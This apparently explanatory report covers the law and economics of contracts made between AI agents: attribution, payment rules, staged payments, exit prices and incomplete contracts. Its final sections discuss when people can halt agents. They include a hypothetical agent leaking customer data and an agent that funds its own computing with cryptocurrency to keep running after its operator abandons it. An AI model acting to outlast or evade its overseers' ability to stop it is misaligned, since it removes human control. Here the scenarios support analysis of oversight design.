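GPT-4.1 and Haiku did not need a contract to cooperate, and the coded contract reduced their combined score by about 10 to 14 points. Without it, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 and earned more than Haiku. The contract made their scores almost equal, mostly by reducing what GPT-4.1 earned.

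## Who is legally bound when an AI agent makes an agreement?

In the games that Wyse and colleagues ran, software carried out every coded contract. In a real market, a party that loses out may have to go to court, and the court needs a person or company it can order to pay. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that US law gives AI systems no legal personhood, so nobody can sue an agent, and the agent cannot own the assets it manages. Courts instead attribute the agent's actions to a person or company, even if nobody there expected those actions.

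*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

### How two programs can form a contract

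The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model text for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute, and the federal E-SIGN Act also gives effect to electronic signatures.

Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The retailer therefore can't escape a purchase just because no employee saw it. The drafters explain in their commentary that the intention a contract needs comes from the people who program and use the machines.

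The Act leaves most of contract law unchanged, including the rules on fraud, duress and mistake. Its drafters were thinking of systems such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They foresaw that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one expressly covers systems that are not deterministic and contracts whose terms are written in computer code. Under the model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

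### Tools and agents

The law has two ways of attributing a program's actions to the company that uses it. Both lead to the same result unless the program exceeds its instructions.

The drafters of the US Act treat an electronic agent as a tool. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". On this view, the retailer's instructions to its agent are not the seller's concern.

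Under agency law, which courts developed for employees and other human representatives, whether a deal binds the principal (the person or organisation represented) depends on the representative's authority. Actual authority is what the principal allowed the representative to do. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative may make the deal. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards, and is then bound as if it had agreed from the start.

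An AI system is not an agent in this legal sense, but courts may well borrow these doctrines. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that a court can settle whether a transaction binds a human principal without deciding whether the machine has consciousness or intent.

### An agent with a $500 limit agrees to pay $800

Suppose the retailer tells its purchasing agent to spend at most $500 on packing boxes. The agent agrees to pay $800, and the supplier's agent ships the boxes. No employee at either company has seen the deal.

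If a US court treats the agent as a tool, the retailer probably owes $800, though the Act does not fully settle the question. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the drafters include acts of that person's electronic agent. But their example is a computer that orders goods within its set parameters, and this agent's order was outside its parameters.

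Under agency law, the purchasing agent had no actual authority to spend $800, so the supplier has to show apparent authority or ratification. The supplier has a good case for apparent authority if the retailer gave the agent a company account, paid for its earlier orders without complaint and didn't tell the supplier about the limit. The case is weak if the order arrived with a signed $500 limit, which AP2's mandates can carry. If a manager learns the price on Monday and the warehouse uses the boxes on Tuesday, the retailer has probably ratified the deal, regardless of what the agent was allowed to do. To preserve the option of rejecting the deal, the retailer should object promptly and offer to return the boxes.

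In a country that has enacted the Model Law, article 7 attributes the order to the retailer unless the two companies have agreed on another procedure, such as requiring an employee's signature for any order above $500. Without such a procedure, attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the retailer a possible defence. The supplier cannot rely on the order if two things are true:

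- the retailer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it, and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it.

The supplier might not notice anything wrong with a price of $800 for boxes that usually cost $500, but it would notice a price of $80,000. The signed limit would help the retailer meet the second condition. But if the retailer's agent had already overspent twice that month, the retailer could have expected it to happen again, and the defence would fail even if the supplier knew about the limit. The article doesn't define what a company "knows" when only its software has read a message. A court could plausibly hold that the supplier should have known what its own agent received.

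The retailer might also argue that the order was a mistake. The US Act has a special rule for errors in section 10. According to the drafters' commentary, it covers a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. Here the retailer's own agent made the error, so the general law of mistake applies instead. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reads section 10 more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases by their own agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

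The result would be different if the agent had sent "$500" and a transmission fault had changed it to "$800". Suppose both companies had agreed to use a check for such faults, and only the supplier skipped it. If the check would have caught the fault, the retailer could avoid the effect of the changed message.

### Which records decide it

An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, calls a deal "misauthorized" when the principal delegated something to a genuine agent but did not mean to allow the result. According to the article, these cases are likely to be harder than fraud, partly because each party has only some of the evidence.

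The retailer has the instruction that set the limit, and it needs to prove that the limit existed before the order. The supplier has the messages its agent received, which show whether the limit was visible. The payment company knows which credentials the agent used, and the company that provides the agent may have a log of why the agent accepted $800. That log is weaker evidence if the agent's own language model wrote it, because the model's explanation may not reflect what caused the decision, just as a model's written plan may not reflect what caused its move.

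The retailer may also have a claim against the provider. That claim is strong if the retailer entered $500 in a spending-limit field and the software ignored it. Claims based on vague instructions are more difficult. A briefing on agent payments, also on Mondaq, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. The statutes don't resolve such disputes between users and providers, so courts would have to decide them case by case. Providers can disclaim responsibility in their terms, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find a complete disclaimer too unfair to enforce.

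### How the payment method changes the answer

Payment law determines who is out of pocket while the parties argue. The first three rows of the table are based on the US rules in the Mondaq briefing, and the last two add a stablecoin payment and an unpaid invoice for comparison. The first two rows apply only if the buyer is a consumer, such as a family whose agent overspent on furniture.

| Payment | Rule | Who starts out with the loss |
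|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The law presumes the consumer authorised it if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions | Buyer |
| Consumer credit card | Authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the buyer can dispute goods that it did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | Often the seller |
| Business bank transfer | Binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | Buyer |
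| Stablecoin (a digital currency tied to, say, the dollar) | The blockchain offers no reversal once the transfer is final | Buyer |
| Invoice, not yet paid | No money has moved | Seller |

None of these rules determines whether the retailer and the supplier have a contract. The retailer has to sue to get money back if it paid by bank transfer, and the supplier has to sue for the price if the retailer has not paid. Because the limit and the price differ by only $300, suing may cost more than either could win, so whoever has the money is likely to keep it.

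Card networks have begun to require better evidence. According to the same briefing, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that complies avoids fines from the network but can still face a claim from its customer.

### A shared record of the terms

In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that agent commerce needs its own legal infrastructure. According to the association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, their central claim is that market competition probably won't supply this infrastructure, and that courts and regulators will then apply doctrines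 designed for people, with costly and inconsistent results.

Online shopping became dependable partly because buyers clicked "I agree" and someone kept a record. Two agents making a deal may leave no such record. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) introduces an interview in which McCormack and Hoffman also discuss class actions over errors that agents repeat. If a faulty agent overpays by $300 in each of 10,000 deals, losses too small to take to court individually add up to $3 million.

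Their strongest argument is about proof. The US Act already settles the basic question of whether two programs can form a contract, and Hoffman himself observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. But a court can't apply those doctrines if it can't find out what the agents agreed.

The association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to supply that proof. The American Arbitration Association's press release lists Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors. In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the American Arbitration Association describes how it works:

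1. The seller publishes its terms where any agent can find them.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and checks them against a fingerprint that the seller has quoted.
3. If the agent accepts them, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side recalculates the fingerprint from its copy and compares it with the one in the payment record.

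The association says that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". A seller can also adopt it without providing much proof. *The Standard*, the core of a draft specification from before the launch, requires only a link to the terms. The fingerprint, a signed acceptance and a choice of how to resolve disputes are all optional. A seller that publishes only the link can replace the document after the sale, much as a buyer could replace the acceptance test under PACT's first draft.

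For the packing boxes, the protocol could prove the supplier's return policy and which law governs the sale, but not that the retailer had set a $500 limit. The retailer would still need something like an AP2 mandate to prove that limit. In a podcast, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association lists agent authority and model mistakes among the problems the protocol does not solve.

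The association also has a commercial interest in the protocol, since it sells dispute resolution and the protocol lets parties name a provider in advance. It intends to pass control of the protocol to a neutral foundation. The launch shows that large companies support the idea, but it doesn't yet show that agents use the protocol or that a court has relied on it.

The European Law Institute is working on standard terms that companies could use when they contract through automated systems. It has not yet approved the May 2026 draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner. Such terms could settle in advance who bears the loss from an unexpected order, even in a country that never enacts the Model Law.

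### What courts can do that code cannot

Code applies the terms as written, while a court can consider what the parties meant. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues' checker could accept a flight to Rome with a hotel in Naples, but a judge could well find that a holiday contract implies a hotel near the airport on the day the traveller lands.

Courts can also excuse a party that breaks its promise. If a flood destroys the supplier's warehouse, a judge can decide afterwards whether the supplier should have to pay, even if the contract has no exception for floods. The drafters of the US Act stress that courts can still refuse to enforce a deal that is grossly unfair or was obtained by fraud or duress, whatever medium the parties used.

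Courts can also award more than the parties put into escrow. A judgment for sales lost because of late translations can be collected from the translation company's bank account.

A lawsuit over $400 could take months and cost more than the claim, while a smart contract can refund the retailer minutes after a deadline. Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker, can be quicker than a lawsuit. In 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents. A cheap AI arbitrator might make small claims between agents worth bringing, but the parties would then depend on another AI system to interpret their contract.

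If the retailer knows the translation agent only by a blockchain address, it doesn't know whom to sue, even though the law clearly holds the owner responsible. Identity binding, which links an agent to a verified person or company, would help. If the owner lives in another country, that country's courts still have to recognise the judgment before the retailer can collect. Most countries have agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so an arbitration clause can make this step easier, but it doesn't help the retailer find an owner who has disappeared.

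### Should AI systems have contract rights of their own?

Under current law, an AI system can't enforce a promise that someone makes to it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving future AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies, which are not human either, already have these rights.

They argue from human safety, not from the welfare of AI systems. They consider systems that are about as capable as people and pursue goals people don't share. They model the relationship between humans and such systems as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, although both would be better off at peace.

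Contract rights are meant to change those payoffs through trade. Suppose a system agrees to do research for a company in return for computing time. If the company can take the research and withhold the computing time, the system has no reason to cooperate. If the system can sue and keep what it earns, both sides can profit from many small deals, and each would lose future business by attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little for safety alone, because it gives the two sides nothing to trade.

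As in the repeated game between the retailer and the translation company, this works only if each side values its future gains more than what it could win by cheating now. An AI system that could seize everything at once might value that more than future gains. Courts would also have to remain strong enough to enforce judgments against both sides.

One objection to letting an agent make contracts in its own name is that an agent with no assets and no fear of punishment can't be held to account. If the purchasing agent could make such contracts and owned $50, a supplier with a claim for $800 could collect at most $50. The retailer might even prefer this, because it could keep the profits from its agent's good deals and leave suppliers with the losses from bad ones.

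Property rights are a partial answer because they give an AI system something to lose. The law could also require a minimum deposit or insurance, or keep the system's owner liable as well. But taking a system's money deters it only if it acts to keep its money. The models in *CoopEval* responded to payments, but researchers had told them to maximise their points, so the result doesn't show that a model would protect its assets without such an instruction. A company can't go to prison either, but its managers and shareholders lose when the company loses money, and an AI system acting for itself may have nobody in that position.

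A company can already give the purchasing agents of 2026 most of what the proposal would. ClawBank reportedly incorporated both of its negotiating agents in Ohio. A supplier could sue such a company but would first want to know how much money it has.

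## How can a binding arrangement leave the relying party in control?

A supplier that wins in court against a company whose only asset is an AI agent may still collect very little. A relying party can reduce this risk beforehand by choosing terms that keep its possible loss small and leave it other options. Suppose the retailer orders a job from the translation company for 100. If it pays in advance and nothing arrives, it loses the full 100. These figures are invented, and the comparisons based on them are analysis, not published findings.

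### Paying in stages

If the agents split the job into ten equal stages and the retailer pays for each one just before it starts, only a tenth of the price is at risk at a time. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) examined how agents can trade when nobody enforces the deal. Sandholm later built a planner that divides an exchange into chunks for this purpose, as part of eMediator, an electronic commerce server. Dividing the exchange works if both sides always gain more by continuing than by leaving with what they already have.

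Suppose each stage costs the translation company 6 to carry out. The company can save 6 by taking a stage's payment and doing nothing, so it will finish the job if its reputation and future orders are worth more than 6. If the retailer had paid for everything in advance, cheating would save the company 60, and its reputation and future orders would have to be worth more than that. But staging does not help if the company has no reputation or future orders to lose. As in any series of deals with a known end, it would keep the last payment without doing the work. The retailer would expect this and refuse to pay for the last stage, which would leave the company no reason to do the stage before it, and so on back to the first.

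The two sides can also bring in a third party without it handling every payment. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* compares exchanges with a trusted third party, exchanges without one, and exchanges where the third party gets involved only if something goes wrong.

Staging suits the 5,000 product descriptions because the retailer can use the first 500 without the rest. It works less well for a computer program that is useless until it is complete. A retailer that has paid for nine stages of such a program has 90 at risk, and the supplier can demand more money for the last stage. Planning the stages is also harder, because software can quickly find a safe order of delivery when the parts are independent, but not in general when the value of one part depends on the others.

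Each stage also needs its own check and payment. Suppose these add a cost of 0.5 per stage, and there is a one-in-five chance that the translation company disappears with one stage's payment. The expected cost to the retailer is 20.5 with a single payment, 6.3 with six stages and 11 with twenty. Beyond six stages, each extra stage costs more than it saves. The retailer could instead pay after each stage, but then the translation company would risk losing the value of one stage.

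### Caps, deadlines and narrow access

When the price depends on use, the parties can cap it. *TrustedARI* (2026), a design for connecting agents to outside tools, has the client lock the largest amount it expects to spend in an escrow contract. Neither side can withdraw the money alone. After the tool replies, the agent submits a cryptographic proof that the billing figures come from that reply, and the contract pays the fee and refunds the rest. The client cannot lose more than its deposit, but it cannot use that money in the meantime. As with capped x402 payments, the client also relies on honest measurement, because the proof shows only where the figures came from.

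Capping an agent's fee doesn't limit how much of a user's money it can lose. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) therefore proposes two arrangements. If only the fee is at stake, an escrow vault holds it until the job succeeds. If the agent also handles the user's funds, an underwriter covers losses, and the agent's side may have to put up collateral. The user then depends on the underwriter's ability to pay, and someone has to pay for the coverage.

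A deadline with a refund limits how long money stays locked up, but the retailer doesn't get the lost time back. If it needs the files on Friday and another translator would take two days, the deadline has to be Wednesday. The translation company may charge more for the earlier date, and a competent supplier that runs an hour late could lose a job it has almost finished.

The parties can also agree on a period in which either may cancel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for high-value commitments, so that someone can undo a deal that exploited an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that merchants cannot predict demand if buyers cancel at widely varying rates, and that people may supervise their agents less carefully if they can easily undo mistakes. Charging for the right to reverse an action, as an insurer charges a premium or a deductible, would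 leave some of the cost with the people who use that right.

Narrowing an agent's access limits harm that a refund cannot repair. If the retailer sends the translation agent 500 product entries at a time, a leak of one batch exposes only a tenth of the catalogue. Access to payments can be narrowed too. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, Mastercard Agent Pay gives agents substitute card credentials that work within limits set by the user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests letting an agent prove that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance, which would protect its bargaining position.

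The retailer may want to be able to revoke access as well as limit it. Revoking access stops further use, but it cannot retrieve data the translation agent has already copied. Being able to revoke access also gives the retailer power over the translation company, which can't finish a job without the files. The company could reasonably ask to be paid for completed work if the retailer cuts off access halfway.

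### A second supplier and portable data

Staging doesn't reduce the cost of replacing a supplier. If the retailer would have to spend 30 to switch, its exposure under staging is still 40. It could pay a second translation company a fee of 5 to learn its requirements and stand by, which would cut the switching cost to 8.

| Arrangement | Payment at risk | Cost of switching | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
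| Full prepayment | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Ten stages | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ten stages with a standby supplier | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The retailer pays the standby fee of 5 even if nothing goes wrong. Having a standby supplier saves the retailer 22 if the first supplier fails, so the fee is worth paying on average if the chance of failure is above 23%. It may also be worth paying at a lower risk if the retailer cannot afford to lose 40. The standby supplier also protects the retailer against hold-up when the contract comes up for renewal. If both suppliers would otherwise charge the same, the first can demand almost 30 extra before the retailer leaves, but only 8 if the standby supplier is ready.

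The standby supplier has to be able to take over when the first one fails. If both run on the same provider's language model, one outage could stop both. A supplier that has never done any of the work may also need more than 8 to get started. The retailer could test this by giving the standby supplier one of the ten stages.

The retailer could require the translation company to hand over the glossary and past translations in a format that other translators can use, which would make switching to any of them cheaper. The company may then put less effort into the glossary, because a rival could benefit from it. The contract could require the retailer to pay separately for the glossary, or it could let the company keep the parts it developed for other clients.

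Reputations can also be hard to move between platforms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares them to a restaurant's Yelp profile, which the restaurant cannot transfer to Google. A company with a dominant reputation or ID system can benefit from making it incompatible with others, since this shuts out competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged digital platforms to work with one another, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to systems for agents.

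### Agreeing how to renegotiate

If the retailer later wants German descriptions too, the first contract affects how well it can bargain for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that the original terms determine what each side gets if it refuses a new deal. If the contract continues at 100 per job until both sides agree to change it, the retailer can reject a bad offer and keep its Portuguese translations. If the contract ends instead, the retailer may have to accept the offer or pay to switch.

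The parties could agree in advance on a maximum price increase, on someone to set a fair price, or on a month at the old price while the retailer looks for another translator. These terms protect the retailer from a sudden demand for more money, but the translation company bears the risk that its costs will rise. If the price is capped at 110 and the cost of each job rises to 120, the company loses 10 on every job and will want to leave.

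### Paying to leave

Suppose the retailer has paid in advance for translations that are worth 100 to it, and the translation company finds that the work will now cost it 120. An unbreakable contract would force the company to spend 120 to produce something worth 100. If the company can pay the retailer 100 instead, the retailer is as well off as it would have been with the translations, and the company saves 20.

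*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment "soft" if it changes incentives, for instance through a penalty, and "hard" if it removes options. In this case, the 20 is wasted because the commitment is hard. The two sides could avoid the waste if the contract's code allowed cancellation by mutual consent and they agreed on a payment. The retailer would accept anything above 100, and the company would pay anything below 120.

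Legal scholars call a breach of contract an efficient breach when breaking the contract costs less overall than keeping it. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) describes two ways this can happen. The seller's costs may rise, for example because of a strike, or the seller may find another buyer who values the goods more.

A contract could instead list every event that excuses a party. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, see three problems with this for automated agents: the people they represent may not know all the possible events, the number of combinations grows rapidly, and some events are visible to only one side, which can lie about them. Sandholm and Lesser propose giving each side a fixed price for leaving, so that it can leave for any reason without proving anything. The retailer's right to withdraw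 until Wednesday for $50 works this way.

The price of leaving the arrangement has to be set at the right level. The table shows what the translation company does if the retailer has already paid for work that is worth 100 to the retailer.

| Price of leaving | If the work costs 80 | If the work costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Leaves, which wastes 20 | Leaves, which saves 20, but the retailer gets only 50 |
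| 100 | Performs | Leaves, which saves 20 |
| 150 | Performs | Performs, which wastes 20 |

If the price of leaving is 50, the company leaves even when the work is worth more than it costs, and if the price is 150, it stays even when the work is worth less than it costs. A price equal to the value of the work gives the best result in both cases. With this price, a principal also knows in advance what halting its own agent would cost.

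Both sides may also stay in a deal that neither wants. If each has found a better partner, each would rather pay to leave than stay, but would prefer that the other leave first and pay. If both wait, the deal goes ahead. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, despite such waiting, contracts with a price for leaving can give both sides a higher expected payoff than unbreakable ones. They can also allow some deals that neither side would otherwise accept. For example, an agent can take on a large job before it has found subcontractors, because it can pay to leave if it finds none. The proofs concern two agents that each want one contract, have no aversion to risk, and may receive outside offers that are independent of each other.

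*Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* recommends fixing remedies in advance, so that agents can work out when to keep a commitment. If the remedy depends on the other party's loss, that party could announce its expected loss, though it would have a reason to exaggerate. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out that penalty clauses may not cover everything that happens, and that a party may use legal arguments to avoid a penalty that has no accepted legal basis.

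### When money is no remedy

Paid exit works only if money can make up for the breach, which it cannot do for a leaked catalogue. The debtor must also be able to pay. If the translation company has only 40 in collectable assets, leaving costs it at most 40, even if the contract says 100. It will leave whenever doing the work would cost more than 40, and the retailer will be at least 60 short. A deposit of 100 would solve this, but the company would have to tie up as much money as the job is worth.

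The retailer can use both kinds of commitment in one contract. A checker such as the Airlock could block any attempt to send the catalogue elsewhere. The translation company would keep the right to buy its way out of delivering, which software could not force it to do anyway.

### Why every contract has gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. A complete contract would say what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such contracts are routinely impossible, for several reasons:

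- People cannot foresee everything, and writing down what they can foresee takes time and money.
- A court or other enforcer may be unable to verify some facts at a reasonable cost.
- The parties may expect to know more later and leave a question open until then.
- One side may avoid a subject because raising it would reveal something. For example, a translation company that plans to replace its model next month might not propose a clause about changes of model.

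Adding more terms can also make a contract worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economic research on workers whose employers can measure only part of what they do. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, if the retailer pays for each stage after counting 500 descriptions, the translation agent has a reason to work quickly and neglect quality. A fixed payment might give better results if nobody can check quality reliably.

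Much of the paper is about a similar problem in designing AI systems. A designer gives a system a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, but cannot anticipate every situation the system will face. A robot that earns rewards for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path if the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person with an equally brief contract would normally walk around the vase, because they know courts, employers and other people would hold them responsible for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict how a community would judge an action. They don't think a designer could just list the community's rules, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, for example, people may not care about the vase.

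### Who should fill them?

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody has to decide what happens. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, economists usually give this power to the side whose decisions outside the contract affect the joint value more, although the other side then invests less, as in Grossman and Hart's model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent makes less effort to learn about its work if a well-informed principal can overrule it. If the retailer can change every word of every description, the translation company may not bother to find out what Portuguese customers like.

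The parties can instead leave gaps in the agreement for an outsider to fill, such as a judge or arbitrator, who will know more when the question arises. A language model could also fill them, but the one that judged contracts for Wyse and colleagues decided only whether an agreement covered a square on the board. It is harder to decide what the agents would have agreed to about something they never discussed.

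It makes sense to divide the power to fill gaps according to what is at stake, though this is analysis and not an established rule. The translation agent can choose between two Portuguese words for "jumper", because asking each time would be more trouble than an occasional poor choice. If a gap affects the price, the deadline or who may see the catalogue, neither side should decide alone, since it could use that power for hold-up. The escrow company should not decide either if it earns more from one answer than from the other. For these questions, the parties need a neutral person or body that both have accepted in advance.

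*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming arbitrators and standards of evidence for high-value commitments, but warns that disputes would then be resolved at human speed. Agents could complete hundreds more orders before an arbitrator rules on the first, so the contract also needs a rule that applies until the ruling. That rule might pause new stages and keep the disputed payment in escrow, but release payment for undisputed finished work. If the payment were split equally across ten stages, a dispute over one stage would then tie up a tenth of the total payment instead of all of it.

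### Depending on the mechanism instead

When the retailer uses an escrow service, a checking program or an arbitrator, it depends on that mechanism instead of on the translation company. The retailer gains control only if it can check and replace the mechanism and knows that nobody can change the terms alone. This conclusion is an inference from several lines of research, none of which tests it as a whole.

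A mechanism can be easier to check than a trading partner, as with the Airlock, whose software both sides can verify. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording how the parties deal with each remaining assumption. A proof may establish it, a named party may take responsibility for it, tests or monitoring may reduce the risk that it is false, or the parties may knowingly accept that risk. If a payment provider later changes its access rules, the record shows which contracts need review. A retailer that can't read code or proofs would still have to rely on an expert it trusts.

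Being able to check a mechanism does not help much if there is no alternative to it. In the Agent Commerce Protocol that Xiong and colleagues examined, a client may have thousands of agents to choose from, but every job settles through the same escrow contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before it pays the agent.

Suppose the retailer has 100 jobs under way, each with a different supplier, and has 10 at risk in each. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected loss is 10, and a loss above 50 is very unlikely. If a single escrow contract holds all the money and has a 1% chance of failing, the expected loss is also 10, but the retailer has a 1% chance of losing the full 1,000. A shared mechanism therefore has to be much more reliable than the suppliers to offer the same protection against a large loss.

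Common systems can also be hard to replace after people discover a weakness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol doesn't verify these routes. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out false routes and made the site unavailable worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes. More generally, leaving a common protocol can cut a network off from important traffic, and the benefits of switching may appear only once enough others have switched.

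Someone still needs the power to repair a mechanism, but requiring consent from both the retailer and the translation company for each change protects the retailer. An escrow operator with thousands of customers cannot ask all of them, but it could announce changes in advance and apply them only to new jobs. If it gives seven days' notice and a job takes three, the retailer can finish its current order under the old rules and take the next one to another escrow service.

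## Can people still stop or change what agents have bound themselves to do?

An escrow service can give a week's notice before it changes its rules, but a company whose agent starts to misbehave may need to stop it within minutes. Suppose the translation company's staff notice on Wednesday that their agent seems to be sending customer data to an unknown address. They halt it halfway through the retailer's job, and the retailer loses 30.

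If the company can cancel at any time and owes nothing, the retailer bears the loss and will give little weight to the company's next promise. If the company cannot cancel, for instance because the agent runs on protected hardware with no off switch, the retailer can rely on the work, but the data keeps leaking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to agents.

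A contract can ease this conflict by letting people stop the agent without ending the commitment. In law, the translation company made the promise, not its agent, so the company can switch the agent off and still owe the retailer the translations or the 30.

The table compares ways to write this into the contract. It assumes that 3 of the 30 comes from the unfinished day's work and 27 from moving to another translator.

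| What the contract provides | Can the company halt at once? | Company pays | Loss left with the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling at will | Yes | 0 | 30 |
| No cancelling | No | Nothing, as the work continues | 0 |
| Compensation from a deposit of 10 | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| Compensation from a deposit of 30 | Yes | 30 | 0 |
| One day's work at a time | Yes | 3 | 27 |
| A manager's approval before signing | If the approved contract allows it | What that contract sets | The rest of the 30 |

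### Compensation from a deposit

In an emergency, the company can use the paid exit described earlier if there is a deposit of 30, and the retailer recovers its loss. But the escrow holder must be able to release the money without the halted agent. If it needs signatures from both agents, switching one off locks up the compensation meant for the other side. The contract could treat an hour without a progress report as a halt, but then a network failure would also cost the company 30.

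Having to pay can also make people slow to act on a suspicion. Let p be the probability that the agent really is leaking data, and H the harm the company will suffer if it is and nobody stops it. Halting is worth the payment if

pH > 30

If the harm H is 200, the staff should halt the agent once the probability p of that harm exceeds 15%. If halting it would forfeit a deposit of 100, they would wait until p exceeded 50%. If customers would bear 150 of the harm and the company only 50, even a deposit of 30 would make the company wait until p exceeded 60%.

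A fund that all the sellers on a marketplace pay into could cover 20 of the 30. The company would then pay 10 and halt the agent at 20%, and the retailer would still get its full 30. But sellers would have less reason to prevent the faults that make halts necessary.

### Short and narrow commitments

Promising one day's work at a time reduces what the company owes but shifts 27 of the loss to the retailer, which would need a standby translator to reduce it. Three days' notice would give the retailer time to prepare, but a company with a leaking agent cannot wait three days. A contract could therefore require notice for an ordinary withdrawal and payment for a sudden halt.

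An expiry date is most useful for commitments that people have forgotten. The travel contract in Ciliberto and colleagues ends by itself after 30 days, so an agent nobody is watching doesn't keep booking hotels.

The company will also hesitate much longer to halt an agent that serves many customers at once. If the translation agent works for 100 retailers and each would lose 30, halting it means a total loss of 3,000. If each retailer has its own copy of the agent, the staff can stop the copy that misbehaves and let the others finish. But if the fault is in the model that all the copies run on, the staff have to stop every copy.

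### Asking a person first

Ciliberto and colleagues write that having a person approve every action "defeats much of the purpose of delegation". If an agent made 1,000 small contracts a day and a manager took two minutes to approve each one, a day's contracts would take more than 33 hours to approve. Requiring approval for only 2% of them would reduce this to 40 minutes.

The company could require a manager's approval for contracts that would cost more than 20 to halt. This would not reduce the loss on Wednesday, but the manager would have seen the cost before the agent signed and could have refused or asked for cheaper exit terms. The limit would have to apply to the total cost of halting the agent's commitments to each customer. Otherwise, the agent could split a contract into three that each cost 10 to halt.

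People who can intervene may not do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

### Agents with money of their own

A principal can halt an agent only if the principal controls what keeps the agent running. Suppose an agent holds 500 in a digital currency and pays 5 a day for computing. It could run for 100 days after its operator abandoned it, and longer if it found paying customers. Under US law the money belongs to a person or company, but anyone with the key can transfer it on the blockchain. If only the agent has the key, a court order against the owner may have no effect.

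Such an agent would still need a company to host it and a language model to run on. A provider that sells access to its model can cut the agent off if it can tell which customer the agent is. An agent that runs on freely downloadable weights could move to another host, so people would have less power to stop it.

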